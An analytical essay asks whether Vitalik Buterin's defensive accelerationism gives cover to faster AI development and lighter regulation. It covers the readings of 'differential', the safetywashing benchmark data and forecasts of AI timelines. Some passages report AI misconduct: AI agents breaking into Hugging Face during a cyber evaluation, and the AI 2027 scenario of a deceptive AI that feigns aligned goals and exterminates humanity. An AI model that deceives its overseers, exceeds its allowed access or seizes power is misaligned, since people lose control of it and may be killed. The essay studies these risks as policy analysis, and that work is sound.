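# Is Defensive Accelerationism Cover for Faster AI and Less Regulation?

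## What is defensive accelerationism, and what is it accused of covering for?

Defensive accelerationism, usually written d/acc, is a proposal to speed up inventions that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, ahead of inventions that make harm easier. Its supporters want to do this without giving more power to a central authority. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, coined the name in an essay published on 27 November 2023, and Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, has since built a programme around it. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI suspect that the word "defensive" rarely stops anyone from building anything, and that it mainly makes faster AI development, and opposition to regulating it, look responsible.

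### The quarrel of autumn 2023

Buterin was joining an argument already under way. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He held that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems that technology creates. He also claimed that slowing AI causes deaths, and that the deaths an unbuilt AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He listed the precautionary principle as an enemy. This is roughly the rule that people should hold a new technology back until they have good reason to think it safe. He also counted "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society. He did not name any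 technology that anyone should hold back, which puts the manifesto close to unconditional techno-optimism, the view that faster progress is good whatever its direction.

Andreessen closed with a list of "patron saints" that includes Adam Smith and @BasedBeffJezos, a pseudonymous account that is the best-known voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. That movement wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible, and it opposes efforts to slow that progress. On the other side, the AI safety camp included researchers, funders and campaigners who think that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, could kill everyone or take control from humans. Many of them want governments or companies to slow its development. The camp overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited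 money and time.

The argument became front-page news on 17 November, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, described the fight as one between effective altruists and e/acc, with Andreessen on the e/acc side. Buterin was more careful, and wrote only that the dispute had involved many discussions about the dangers of superintelligent AI and whether OpenAI was moving too fast.

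Buterin published his own essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023), ten days after the dismissal. Fortune (2023) presented the 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen, while Unchained tied it to the rift at OpenAI; its opening paragraph mentions both. Buterin agreed with much of Andreessen's manifesto. He pointed out that life expectancy had risen over the past century despite dips during the world wars, and he called the costs of a decade's delay "incredibly high". But he disagreed with Andreessen about direction, arguing that some kinds of technology improve the world much more reliably than others, and that some can reduce the damage others do. He thought the world invests too much in some directions and too little in others, and that the pursuit of profit will not correct this without deliberate human choice.

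Buterin drew the disagreement as a cartoon, which he described in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism. In the accelerationist's picture, a bear chases a traveller down a single road to a bright castle, so the only mistake is to slow down. In the pessimist's picture, there is no bear and the road ends at a dark castle. In Buterin's own picture, the bear is there but the road forks, with one branch leading to a bright castle and the other to a dark one, so the traveller has to keep moving and choose the right branch.

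He also treated AI as an exception to his general optimism. In one section heading he called it "fundamentally different from other tech". In 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at around 10%. By the time of the interview he had lowered his estimate to 8% or 9%, partly because AI had advanced more slowly over the previous year than many people had expected.

The claim about profit is incomplete because Buterin never specifies how to change the market so that safety pays. The scientist Michael Nielsen pointed this out within two days in a mostly admiring commentary, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023). Safety is often a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they have paid, so companies supply too little of it. Nielsen's example was the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they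 created. If that is right, defensive technology is harder to finance from ordinary investment returns, and anyone who tries will be tempted to call profitable things defensive.

### What the "d" stands for

Buterin let the letter stand for four words: defence, decentralization, democracy and differential.

Defence refers to the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to protect. Buterin favours defensive technology partly because it would save lives and partly for political reasons. He thinks free and open government does better where defence is easy, and his standard example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it from its neighbours. He expects people on an open steppe, where everyone is exposed to attack, to end up either conquering or conquered. Defensive technology would give more of the world the kind of protection that Switzerland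 got from its mountains.

Decentralization and democracy limit how this can be done. Buterin regards a world government with total surveillance as one of the disasters to avoid, even though it might also keep people safe. He reported a set of polls asking whether people would rather let a single body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay the technology by ten years for everyone. Delay won a majority in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. Nielsen fairly objected that Buterin's followers are largely people who want alternatives to state-run currency, so their distrust of central bodies is no surprise. The polls are weak evidence about the public, but they show that an audience friendly to technology could prefer a delay to a monopoly.

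"Differential" is the oldest of the four ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He doubted that anyone could permanently block a lucrative technology, but he thought people could influence how fast each technology arrived, and therefore the order. He recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies.

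To see why both halves of Bostrom's advice matter, suppose a dangerous capability is eight years away and the defence against it is ten years away. Speeding up the defence by three years would make it arrive first, and so would delaying the danger by three years. Speeding up both by three years would still leave the world exposed for two years, only sooner. The name "d/acc" refers to the accelerating half of the advice, and Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, conceded that his first essay had offered no specific strategy to "slow down the bad".

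Buterin sorted defensive technologies into four kinds, two for the world of atoms and two for the world of bits:

- Physical defence covers resilience as well as fortification. One example is Starlink, the satellite internet service, which keeps people connected when they cannot rely on infrastructure on the ground. Buterin is wary of weapons work under this heading, because a tool that someone builds for one war may turn up in another.
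- Biological defence is protection against disease, natural or engineered. Buterin imagines a plague in which each infected person infects 18 others, and guesses that filtering or ultraviolet treatment of indoor air could cut that number to nine or fewer before anybody changes their behaviour.
- Cyber defence covers cases where any reasonable person would agree who the attacker is. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, is a cryptographic method by which a user could show a website that they are a unique human being without revealing which one.
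- Information defence deals with scams, fakes and misinformation, where people disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users attach corrections to posts and other users vote on which corrections appear, under an algorithm that anyone can inspect.

Neither side of the AI debate would object to much in this list. A person can want cleaner indoor air whether they think OpenAI should stop tomorrow or double its spending.

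### Praise from both camps

Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, told Buterin he thought the essay might be the only thing that Andreessen and the account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever both shared approvingly. That account campaigns on the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The essay's acknowledgements show a similar spread. Buterin thanked Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, alongside Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. He thanked them for "feedback and review", which does not necessarily mean that they agreed with him.

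Pleasing both camps understandably made people suspicious, because the camps disagree about whether to slow down the most capable AI systems. Andreessen should have been annoyed if Buterin had told the companies building them to stop, and the extinction campaigners should have been annoyed if he had told governments to stand aside. If both were pleased, perhaps he had left the disputed question open. Wiblin put roughly this to him as the view a cynic might take. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that essays can influence what people choose to build as well as what laws they pass. He thought he could achieve more that way than by pushing on "the big one-dimensional lever". That is a reasonable account of where his influence lies, but it partly supports the cynic's view, because he chose not to concentrate on the question the two camps were fighting over.

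His message to AI developers adds to the suspicion. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin observed that the safety movement mostly tells developers to stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes. D/acc would tell them to "build, and build profitable things", but to be much more selective about which. Unchained also quoted him calling d/acc a subspecies of e/acc. For a developer who wants to keep building, Buterin's advice differs from e/acc's only to the extent that being "selective" rules out some projects.

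Still, praise from both camps doesn't show whether d/acc is empty. Buterin thought they welcomed his essay because he took seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that it will produce a totalitarian world government, while most writers focus on one and dismiss the other. Opponents do sometimes share a concern without realizing it. But each camp may also have read the essay for the half it liked. Sharing an essay doesn't commit anyone to acting on it, so Andreessen's approval doesn't show whether he ever turned down an investment because of it, or whether he would have.

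Buterin has given one of the clearest statements of the charge. When Wiblin raised possible objections, Buterin said that a safety advocate could complain that e/acc supporters would abuse d/acc by claiming to be the ones making the defensive version of a technology. He had "some sympathy" with this because he had watched it happen in Ethereum. When he publishes a post recommending something, he said, people redescribe what they were already doing as a contribution to his vision, so perhaps 10% of the response is a change in behaviour and 90% is a change in the story. He said good slogans need "teeth of some kind", in the hands of people who care more about the goal than the profit. He then asked whether this was a criticism of d/acc or of every attempt to improve the world. His reply is partly fair, but some movements do acquire teeth, and it doesn't settle whether d/acc is one of them.

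Wiblin had just described the opposite fear. An accelerationist might worry that people will use d/acc to obstruct whatever anyone is building by arguing that they should always be building something else. Both fears arise because "defensive" is loosely defined, so a builder can interpret it broadly to include a project and an opponent can interpret it narrowly to exclude the same project.

### Three claims inside one charge

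The word "cover" invites people to run several accusations together. Here it means a justification that makes a course of action look responsible without changing it. The charge then contains three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false:

- The constraint claim is that "differential" excludes very little, so that people who adopt d/acc go on building, funding and supporting much what they would have anyway.
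- The use claim is that investors and policy advocates cite d/acc to justify developing AI faster or regulating it less.
- The effect claim is that AI is advancing faster, or under fewer rules, than it would have if nobody had coined the label.

Evidence for the constraint claim has to come from people's choices. A constraint is binding if it leads someone to refuse, delay or oppose something they would otherwise have built, funded or supported. A single refusal on d/acc grounds that involved a significant sacrifice would show that the idea can bind somebody, though not that it usually does. The use claim can be checked against the public record of what funds write in their investment theses and what advocates tell legislators. The doctrine's strictness doesn't settle the use claim, because people can quote a strict doctrine selectively or leave a loose one unexploited for years.

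The effect claim is by far the hardest to establish, because it needs a comparison with a world in which the label never existed. Buterin's rough figures from Ethereum unexpectedly give some reason to doubt an effect on speed. If 90% of the response to a new idea is to redescribe existing work, the idea has failed to constrain people, but it has not made them build faster either, because they were already building. The label would have to affect speed in some other way, such as by drawing in money or talent that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. It could affect regulation if a legislator dropped a bill after hearing that defensive technology would serve the same purpose.

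None of the three is a claim about motives. An investor may sincerely believe that an AI security company will protect people, yet the defensive label may not have influenced the decision to fund it. A cynic may adopt the label for publicity and then find that employees and customers hold the company to it. A weak constraint or a convenient argument isn't enough to show that someone adopted d/acc in bad faith. That would take evidence of what the person privately believed, such as internal messages or testimony.

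## What would "differential" have to rule out to be a real constraint?

A constraint has to forbid something, and Buterin has described d/acc in ways that forbid very different amounts. In his first essay, Buterin wrote that technologies which favour offence "should be discouraged". A year later, Buterin asked people to build technologies that "shift the offense/defense balance toward defense", which they could do without discouraging anyone. A person who took up d/acc could plausibly claim to be following any of three rules:

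- The weak reading asks people to add defences and holds nothing back. At most, it forbids ignoring defence altogether. A company that makes attack tools could comply by opening a department that makes protective ones.
- The relative reading asks that defence grow faster than offence. It forbids work that helps attackers more than defenders, but people may still strengthen attackers if they strengthen defenders more.
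- The strong reading asks people not to bring dangerous capabilities forward. It forbids any project that makes such a capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would, however much the project also does for defence.

The weak reading can't constrain anyone, because it never gives grounds to refuse, delay or oppose a project. Andreessen, who thinks technology can solve the problems technology creates, could accept it without changing his mind. Buterin's definition of d/acc is closest to the relative reading, while what he wrote about superintelligence is closer to the strong one. But he also warned that "even sectoral slowdowns are risky" because the sectors of an economy depend on each other.

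Even the strong reading requires less than Bostrom did, because he wanted people to delay dangerous technologies and it only requires them not to speed those technologies up.

### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples are invented for illustration.

If defence improves by 30% while offence improves by 20%, the ratio of defence to offence rises by about 8% (1.30/1.20). That satisfies the relative reading of "differential". But attackers are also 20% stronger, so harm falls only if it depends on the ratio.

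In the plague that Buterin imagined, where each infected person infects 18 others, the spread depends roughly on how contagious the disease is relative to how well people clean the air. If the disease became 20% more contagious and air cleaning became 30% more effective, each infected person would infect about 16.6 others. That is an improvement, but the epidemic would still grow explosively, because an epidemic grows whenever each infected person infects more than one other.

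In other cases the ratio is the wrong measure. If one in ten hospitals never installs the better security, those hospitals face stronger attackers with their old defences. The starting point matters too. If defence had started at 50 and offence at 100, the same growth rates would take them to 65 and 120. The ratio would improve by the same 8%, but the shortfall would widen from 50 to 55.

In the other example, a dangerous capability is due in month 36 and the defence against it in month 48, leaving people exposed for 12 months. A large research effort then moves the danger to month 24 and the defence to month 33. The gap shrinks to nine months, but the danger arrives a year sooner. The effort is acceptable under the relative reading, because the defence moved by 15 months and the danger by only 12, but not under the strong reading.

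I don't think either answer is always right, because it depends on what people would have done with the lost year.

 

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a technology whose risks are uncertain, gives two reasons to value waiting. People learn more about the risks over time, and they have longer to reduce them, whether through laws and institutions or through technical work such as safety research and vaccines. The model also covers cases where harms become harder to mitigate as a technology grows.

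If the chance of disaster in each exposed month is the same on both timetables, the faster one is safer because it leaves nine months of exposure instead of 12. But if the original timetable's extra year of preparation would cut that monthly chance by more than a quarter, the original is safer despite its longer gap. Putting the whole effort into the defence might be better than either. If researchers did that and moved only the defence to month 33, it would arrive three months before the danger. The strong reading allows this plan and gives people a reason to look for it.

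The strong reading forbids making a danger arrive earlier "than it otherwise would", but nobody can observe when it otherwise would have arrived. A developer convinced that a rival will create the same danger first can claim that its own work doesn't make the danger arrive any earlier. If every developer reasons this way, all of them can speed up while each believes it is complying.

It may also be too mild for some dangers. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make once people knew how. If they exist, he thinks the only sensible way to govern them is to stay ignorant of them, and d/acc does not address how to do that. Leaving such a discovery on its existing timetable would only delay the catastrophe.

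*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that countries and companies may struggle to coordinate a delay across every risky technology, including advanced AI, advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and that delaying AI alone could leave humanity facing the others first. It still suggests that delaying AI by another year might reduce the total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous of these technologies to introduce. It doesn't extend the argument to delays of hundreds of years.

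### When the same system attacks and defends

All three readings assume that people can tell defence from offence. This is easy with an air filter, but Nielsen expected it to be surprisingly hard in general, because people can use most technologies both to protect and to harm. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A group could also kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. He thought it was often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though people can be sincerely wrong about that too.

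Buterin had anticipated some of this. He compared "defence" to "freedom", a word that people find useful even though they argue about what counts. He wrote that nuclear weapons favour offence while nuclear power favours neither side, and that ambiguity at the edges is a reason to understand a principle better, not to drop it. That is a good answer when a technology's uses can be separated, as with bombs and power stations. It is much weaker for general-purpose AI, where the ambiguity is central because one trained model can serve both offence and defence, and an improvement in its reasoning is likely to help with both.

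The mathematician John von Neumann made a broader version of this argument in a 1955 article that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes. He thought technologies were so intertwined that, in the long run, people could not hold back one harmful form without stopping all technological progress. He wrote that even attempts to separate secret military science from open science succeed for only perhaps five years.

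Nielsen's commentary contains some evidence against this. He points out that people have given up or restricted asbestos, the pesticide DDT and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. He thinks humanity is quite good at abandoning dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones. But people could give up CFCs without giving up chemistry, whereas advanced AI looks closer to von Neumann's case, since the dangerous ability and the useful one may come from the same training. His half a decade is still useful, though, because a temporary separation is enough if the defence needs only two or three years to catch up.

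Suppose, for example, that an AI system finds a flaw in a program that would let an outsider take control of a computer. A defender can use the discovery to repair the program, and an attacker can use it to break in. The search is the same in both cases, so the balance depends largely on who can search first and how quickly they can act on what they find. Defenders must write a repair, test it and get users to install it, while an attacker may need only one machine without the repair. Giving both sides the system on the same day could therefore favour attackers for a while, even if years of searching eventually left fewer flaws to find.

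This is the case for letting defenders go first, and the two leading American AI companies both acted on it in 2026. Anthropic gave defenders early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI put stricter terms on the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra than on the rest of the model. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that a limited set of organizations would receive the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers following within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called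 Daybreak.

These terms constrain the release of a model but not its development, because a company can only decide who gets access first once it has built the model. Each company presumably loses some sales by holding back its product. OpenAI did separately delay some development that summer. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August. But the pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. Restrictions on who may use a finished product could not have prevented the break-in.

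Giving defenders access first easily satisfies the weak reading. It can also satisfy the relative reading, if defenders fix flaws faster than attackers obtain a comparable system. It does not satisfy the strong reading if building the model made a dangerous capability arrive sooner. A company can avoid that conclusion only by arguing that someone else was about to build a similar model anyway.

### Measuring whether progress is differential

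The relative reading needs a way to tell whether defence is really gaining. AI safety researchers have a similar problem, because more capable models often score better on safety tests. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this kind of misrepresentation and tries to measure how much opportunity there is for it.

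They collected the scores of several dozen language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then gave each model one overall capability score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single direction along which the models differ most. Among models tuned for conversation, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests. They also ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated how closely each ranking matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

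| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
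| Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | TAP | −42.8% |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity section | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The benchmarks in the top half of the table therefore tracked general capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests did. The researchers concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. They got mostly similar figures when they compared safety scores with the amount of computing power used in training, which suggests that developers could raise many of those scores simply by using more of it.

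A safety property can still be valuable when the correlation is high. People are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, even if the improvement came from making the model bigger. But that improvement was probably coming anyway, so a developer can't use it as evidence that it changed direction. The bottom of the table is more worrying, because the more capable models had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. General progress was improving some safety scores and worsening others, so a developer who reported only the improvements would give a misleading picture of the overall risk.

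Whether progress counts as differential can depend on the measure. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because its formula partly rewards accuracy. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer could therefore use the Brier score to show progress on calibration after only making the model more accurate.

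Instructions about proper use did not prevent this either. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes one set of questions only as a comparison for the real test. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported scores on that set as a safety measure, and those scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability, and that developers claim improved safety only when they have made differential progress. They suggest that the causes of safetywashing include public relations, competition for grants, and a habit of treating whatever safety teams publish as safety work. Their measurements show that developers could mislead people in this way, but not how often anyone means to.

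The figures come from models available in 2024, and some of these benchmarks may behave differently with newer systems. A correlation across models also can't show what caused a score to rise. The method measures test scores rather than harm, so it can't show whether hospitals are safer from hackers. Still, its basic comparison could be adapted to d/acc. A fund that claims to back defensive technology could estimate how much protection general technical progress would have brought without its money, and count only the additional protection. It would also have to report how its investments helped attackers, the equivalent of the negative figures in the table.

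### Who enforces the qualifier?

Even if people agreed on what "differential" means and had a good way to measure it, someone would have to reject the projects that fail, and d/acc gives nobody that job. It relies on followers to build only what meets its criteria and to reward others who do the same with approval and attention. That may work while the rewards for cheating are small, but a founder who expects to lose a market to a less scrupulous rival has a strong incentive to stretch the definition. Later generations may face incentives that make it even harder to keep to a custom they did not choose.

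Buterin's experience with Ethereum is some evidence that social pressure can work. Many people run the network on their own computers, and its supporters did not want more than half of it to run on any one program. Buterin reports that the share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, and he credits deliberate, coordinated action rather than the market. But people who switched programs could presumably still take part in the network, and asking an AI company to give up its most valuable product is a much bigger request.

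Buterin's other example, Gitcoin Grants, is less encouraging. This scheme for funding public goods around Ethereum let people signal that a project was good but not that it was harmful. He proposed negative contributions, so that someone could pay a dollar to reduce the money a project received. He wrote that lots of people hated the idea, and he concluded that dealing with harms through decentralized governance is socially very hard, which is one reason even democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board. This is a serious difficulty for d/acc, which wants to discourage dangerous technologies while avoiding central authority.

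A funder can enforce a rule more easily, since it can refuse to pay. Balvi, which funds work against airborne diseases, requires its projects to be open source, so anyone can inspect and reuse the results. That is a real condition, and some applicants may well have to give up a profitable business model to meet it. It enforces the decentralized part of d/acc, but it would not stop someone from openly publishing a dangerous method.

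Better incentives might reduce the need for anyone to refuse. Nielsen complains that Buterin never specified how the market should change, and different changes would support different readings. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines had earned ten times the profit. Larger rewards would attract people to defence without discouraging anything, which is all the weak reading requires. He also mentions a possible tax on AI in response to its harms, which could make some dangerous projects unprofitable and so come closer to the strong reading. Like a tax, Buterin's later proposals for legal liability and a soft pause would bring in enforcers from outside the movement.

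### Buterin's test for arguments that justify anything

Buterin has since offered a test that applies to d/acc itself. In his 2025 essay *Galaxy brain resistance*, he asks how hard it is to misuse a style of argument to justify whatever someone had already decided to do for other reasons. An argument with low resistance can support almost any conclusion, so it is no reason to believe any particular one. He compares this resistance to falsifiability in science, the idea that a theory should rule out some possible observations.

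The weak reading fails this test because it is compatible with every project. The relative reading does better because it excludes work that plainly favours attackers, but it relies on forecasts. The person who wants to build can adjust these by choosing the period, the measure and who counts as a defender. The strong reading is harder to abuse because defensive benefits can't justify bringing a danger forward. Its weak point is that builders can claim a rival would have done the same thing anyway.

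Buterin has at times used the word "defence" broadly. In 2023 he admitted that people could justifiably accuse him of "shoehorning" some tools for reaching agreement into information defence. By 2025 he was arguing that technologies that help people survive are closely related to those that help them thrive, and he had extended the discussion to brain-computer interfaces and treatments for ageing. These connections may be sound, but each addition makes it easier to fit another project under the label. He does draw a line in the same essay, where he criticized people who call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE", and said that their approach has no answer to the constant danger of catastrophe in a world that favours attackers.

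He recommends two protections against flexible reasoning: holding firm principles that a clever argument can't override, and avoiding incentives that would distort one's judgement. He applies this in his advice to people who want to work on AI safety, telling them not to work for a company that is making frontier, fully autonomous AI advance even faster. A rule like this will sometimes be wrong, since a particular researcher might do more good inside such a company. But anyone who follows it has to turn down the job, even if their own team would be working on defence.

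## Why do AI safety critics say defensive accelerationism slows nothing down?

People who fear superintelligence rarely object to air filters or secure software. They complain that building such things leaves the leading AI companies moving as fast as before. The complaint usually comes in pieces, often from writers who were discussing something else, and the pieces fit together like this:

1. AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be only a few years away. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes people who think it might be less than three.
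2. Defences take longer than that to build and deploy. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, writes that defending against a new threat often takes a coordinated effort by a whole society, which moves at the speed of institutions rather than of technology.
3. No stock of defensive products protects people from a superintelligence that is itself hostile. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, pressed this point against Buterin in a long series of comments.
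4. Attention and political goodwill are limited, so a programme of building displaces a programme of slowing. The closest statement of this concerns a different proposal. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, a newsletter article, complains that a "pause button" for AI appeals to people mainly because it is so hard to object to.
5. So d/acc without brakes favours acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, gives the practical advice that would follow, though not as a comment on d/acc: anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should "maybe stop doing that".

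None of these writers presents the five steps as a single case, and they only imply that d/acc is "cover". Kokotajlo comes closest to saying so in a comment where he imagines a hostile AI and the company that built it funding d/acc projects for show.

### How soon is "a few years"?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with the blogger Scott Alexander and others in April 2025. In it, companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In one of the two endings, that AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

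Forecasts made in 2026 of when general AI will arrive differ by decades. In July, the community forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. The two groups were predicting somewhat different things. The institute set a high bar, asking about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

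The people most associated with short timelines are less certain than the titles of their work suggest. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guesses that most of the team behind the AI 2027 scenario put the chance of transformative superintelligence before 2045 well below 90%. Kokotajlo told readers that the team didn't expect events to move quite as fast as the story. One colleague had wanted him to call it *AI 2028*, and he wished he had listened.

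The premise is only that superintelligence *may* be close, so none of this refutes it. Someone who sees a 10% chance of superintelligence within three years has good reason to ask what d/acc would achieve in that time. But someone who expects it in 2050 could accept the rest of the argument and still think there is time for defences to work. Buterin wrote that his case for defence gets stronger the longer the timelines are, and Kokotajlo agreed in his reply that more time would leave more room to develop and deploy defences.

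### How long one defence takes

Nielsen compares new threats to fire, which is much easier to start than to defend against. People protect themselves with safer materials, building codes and alarms rather than guardrails on matches, and as of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same complaint about timing in reply to Kokotajlo's post, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay. He asked why, if defensive AI will always stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis induced by other AIs.

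This can be compared with the timetable for replacing today's encryption. Much of that encryption relies on mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that quantum computers shouldn't be able to solve either. Cryptographers have already designed the replacements, so most of the remaining work is installing them.

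The move to quantum-resistant encryption is slow. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order to speed it up, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, urged operators of national security systems to move faster, a month before a 1 January deadline in its own standard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organizations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

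An organization first has to find every place where it uses the old methods. The NSA warned that the cryptography in firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, may be difficult to update during the device's lifetime (The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). Some owners will have to buy new hardware.

If AI made the old encryption worthless on each forecast date, finishing the switch to new encryption in 2035 would be about six years too late for people who expect disaster by the end of 2029. It would be about three years too late on the Metaculus date and 15 years early on the expert panel's. The critics are therefore right about this defence if their own timeline is right.

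Two details strengthen the critics' case. The NSA says attackers are already storing encrypted material in the hope of reading it later, and no upgrade can protect what they have taken. The post-quantum algorithms may also need replacing, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that research by Anthropic may lay the groundwork for cracking two of them. Anthropic said its work poses no practical threat today, and the NSA still recommends algorithms of the same general family. Experts also told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they had no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. Still, defenders could spend nine years installing algorithms that AI weakens before they finish.

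On the other hand, 2035 is the date for the slowest large organizations. A bank that upgrades both ends of its connections in 2028 doesn't have to wait for everyone else, and software that doesn't depend on hard-to-upgrade hardware can change much sooner. Buterin also thinks AI would speed up the work. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, as *AI 2027* imagines, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

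The slowness of defence is also an awkward objection to d/acc, because a defence that takes nine years has to be started nine years before it is needed. Slowness does count against relying on defence alone. But a treaty to slow AI would also have to pass through institutions, so anyone who thinks three years is too short to replace encryption should worry about whether it is long enough to negotiate a treaty.

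### Could defences stop a hostile superintelligence?

Buterin responded to *AI 2027* in July 2025, and Kokotajlo reposted the response on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and builds an AI that only pretends to share human goals. That AI and its Chinese counterpart merge into a system called Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 quietly infects most of humanity with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

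Buterin objected that this scenario gives one side almost unlimited powers while everyone else's capabilities stay the same. In it, scientists cure cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people apparently don't use the same technology to protect themselves. He examined each of the AI's weapons in turn.

He guessed that cleaner air could cut disease transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, just enough to stop the growth of his imaginary plague, in which each infected person infects 18 others. The result depends heavily on these guesses. In 2023 he had expected clean air to halve transmission, and with that figure new infections would still double each round.

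On hacking, he argued that a superintelligent bug-finder would help attackers in the short term if they alone had it, but that if everyone had one, developers would find the flaws in their code before releasing it. He cited a downward trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey he had an AI research tool compile, and admitted that many very smart people in cybersecurity are less optimistic. On persuasion, he proposed giving people AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, so that anyone facing a superintelligent manipulator would have the help of an analyst that was only slightly less intelligent.

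He wrote that a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but that an AI already in a powerful position might not attack if it thought the attack could partly fail. His defences would also work only if Consensus-1 did not control all of the world's local security forces, could not hack everyone's defences at once, and did not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wanted to prepare.

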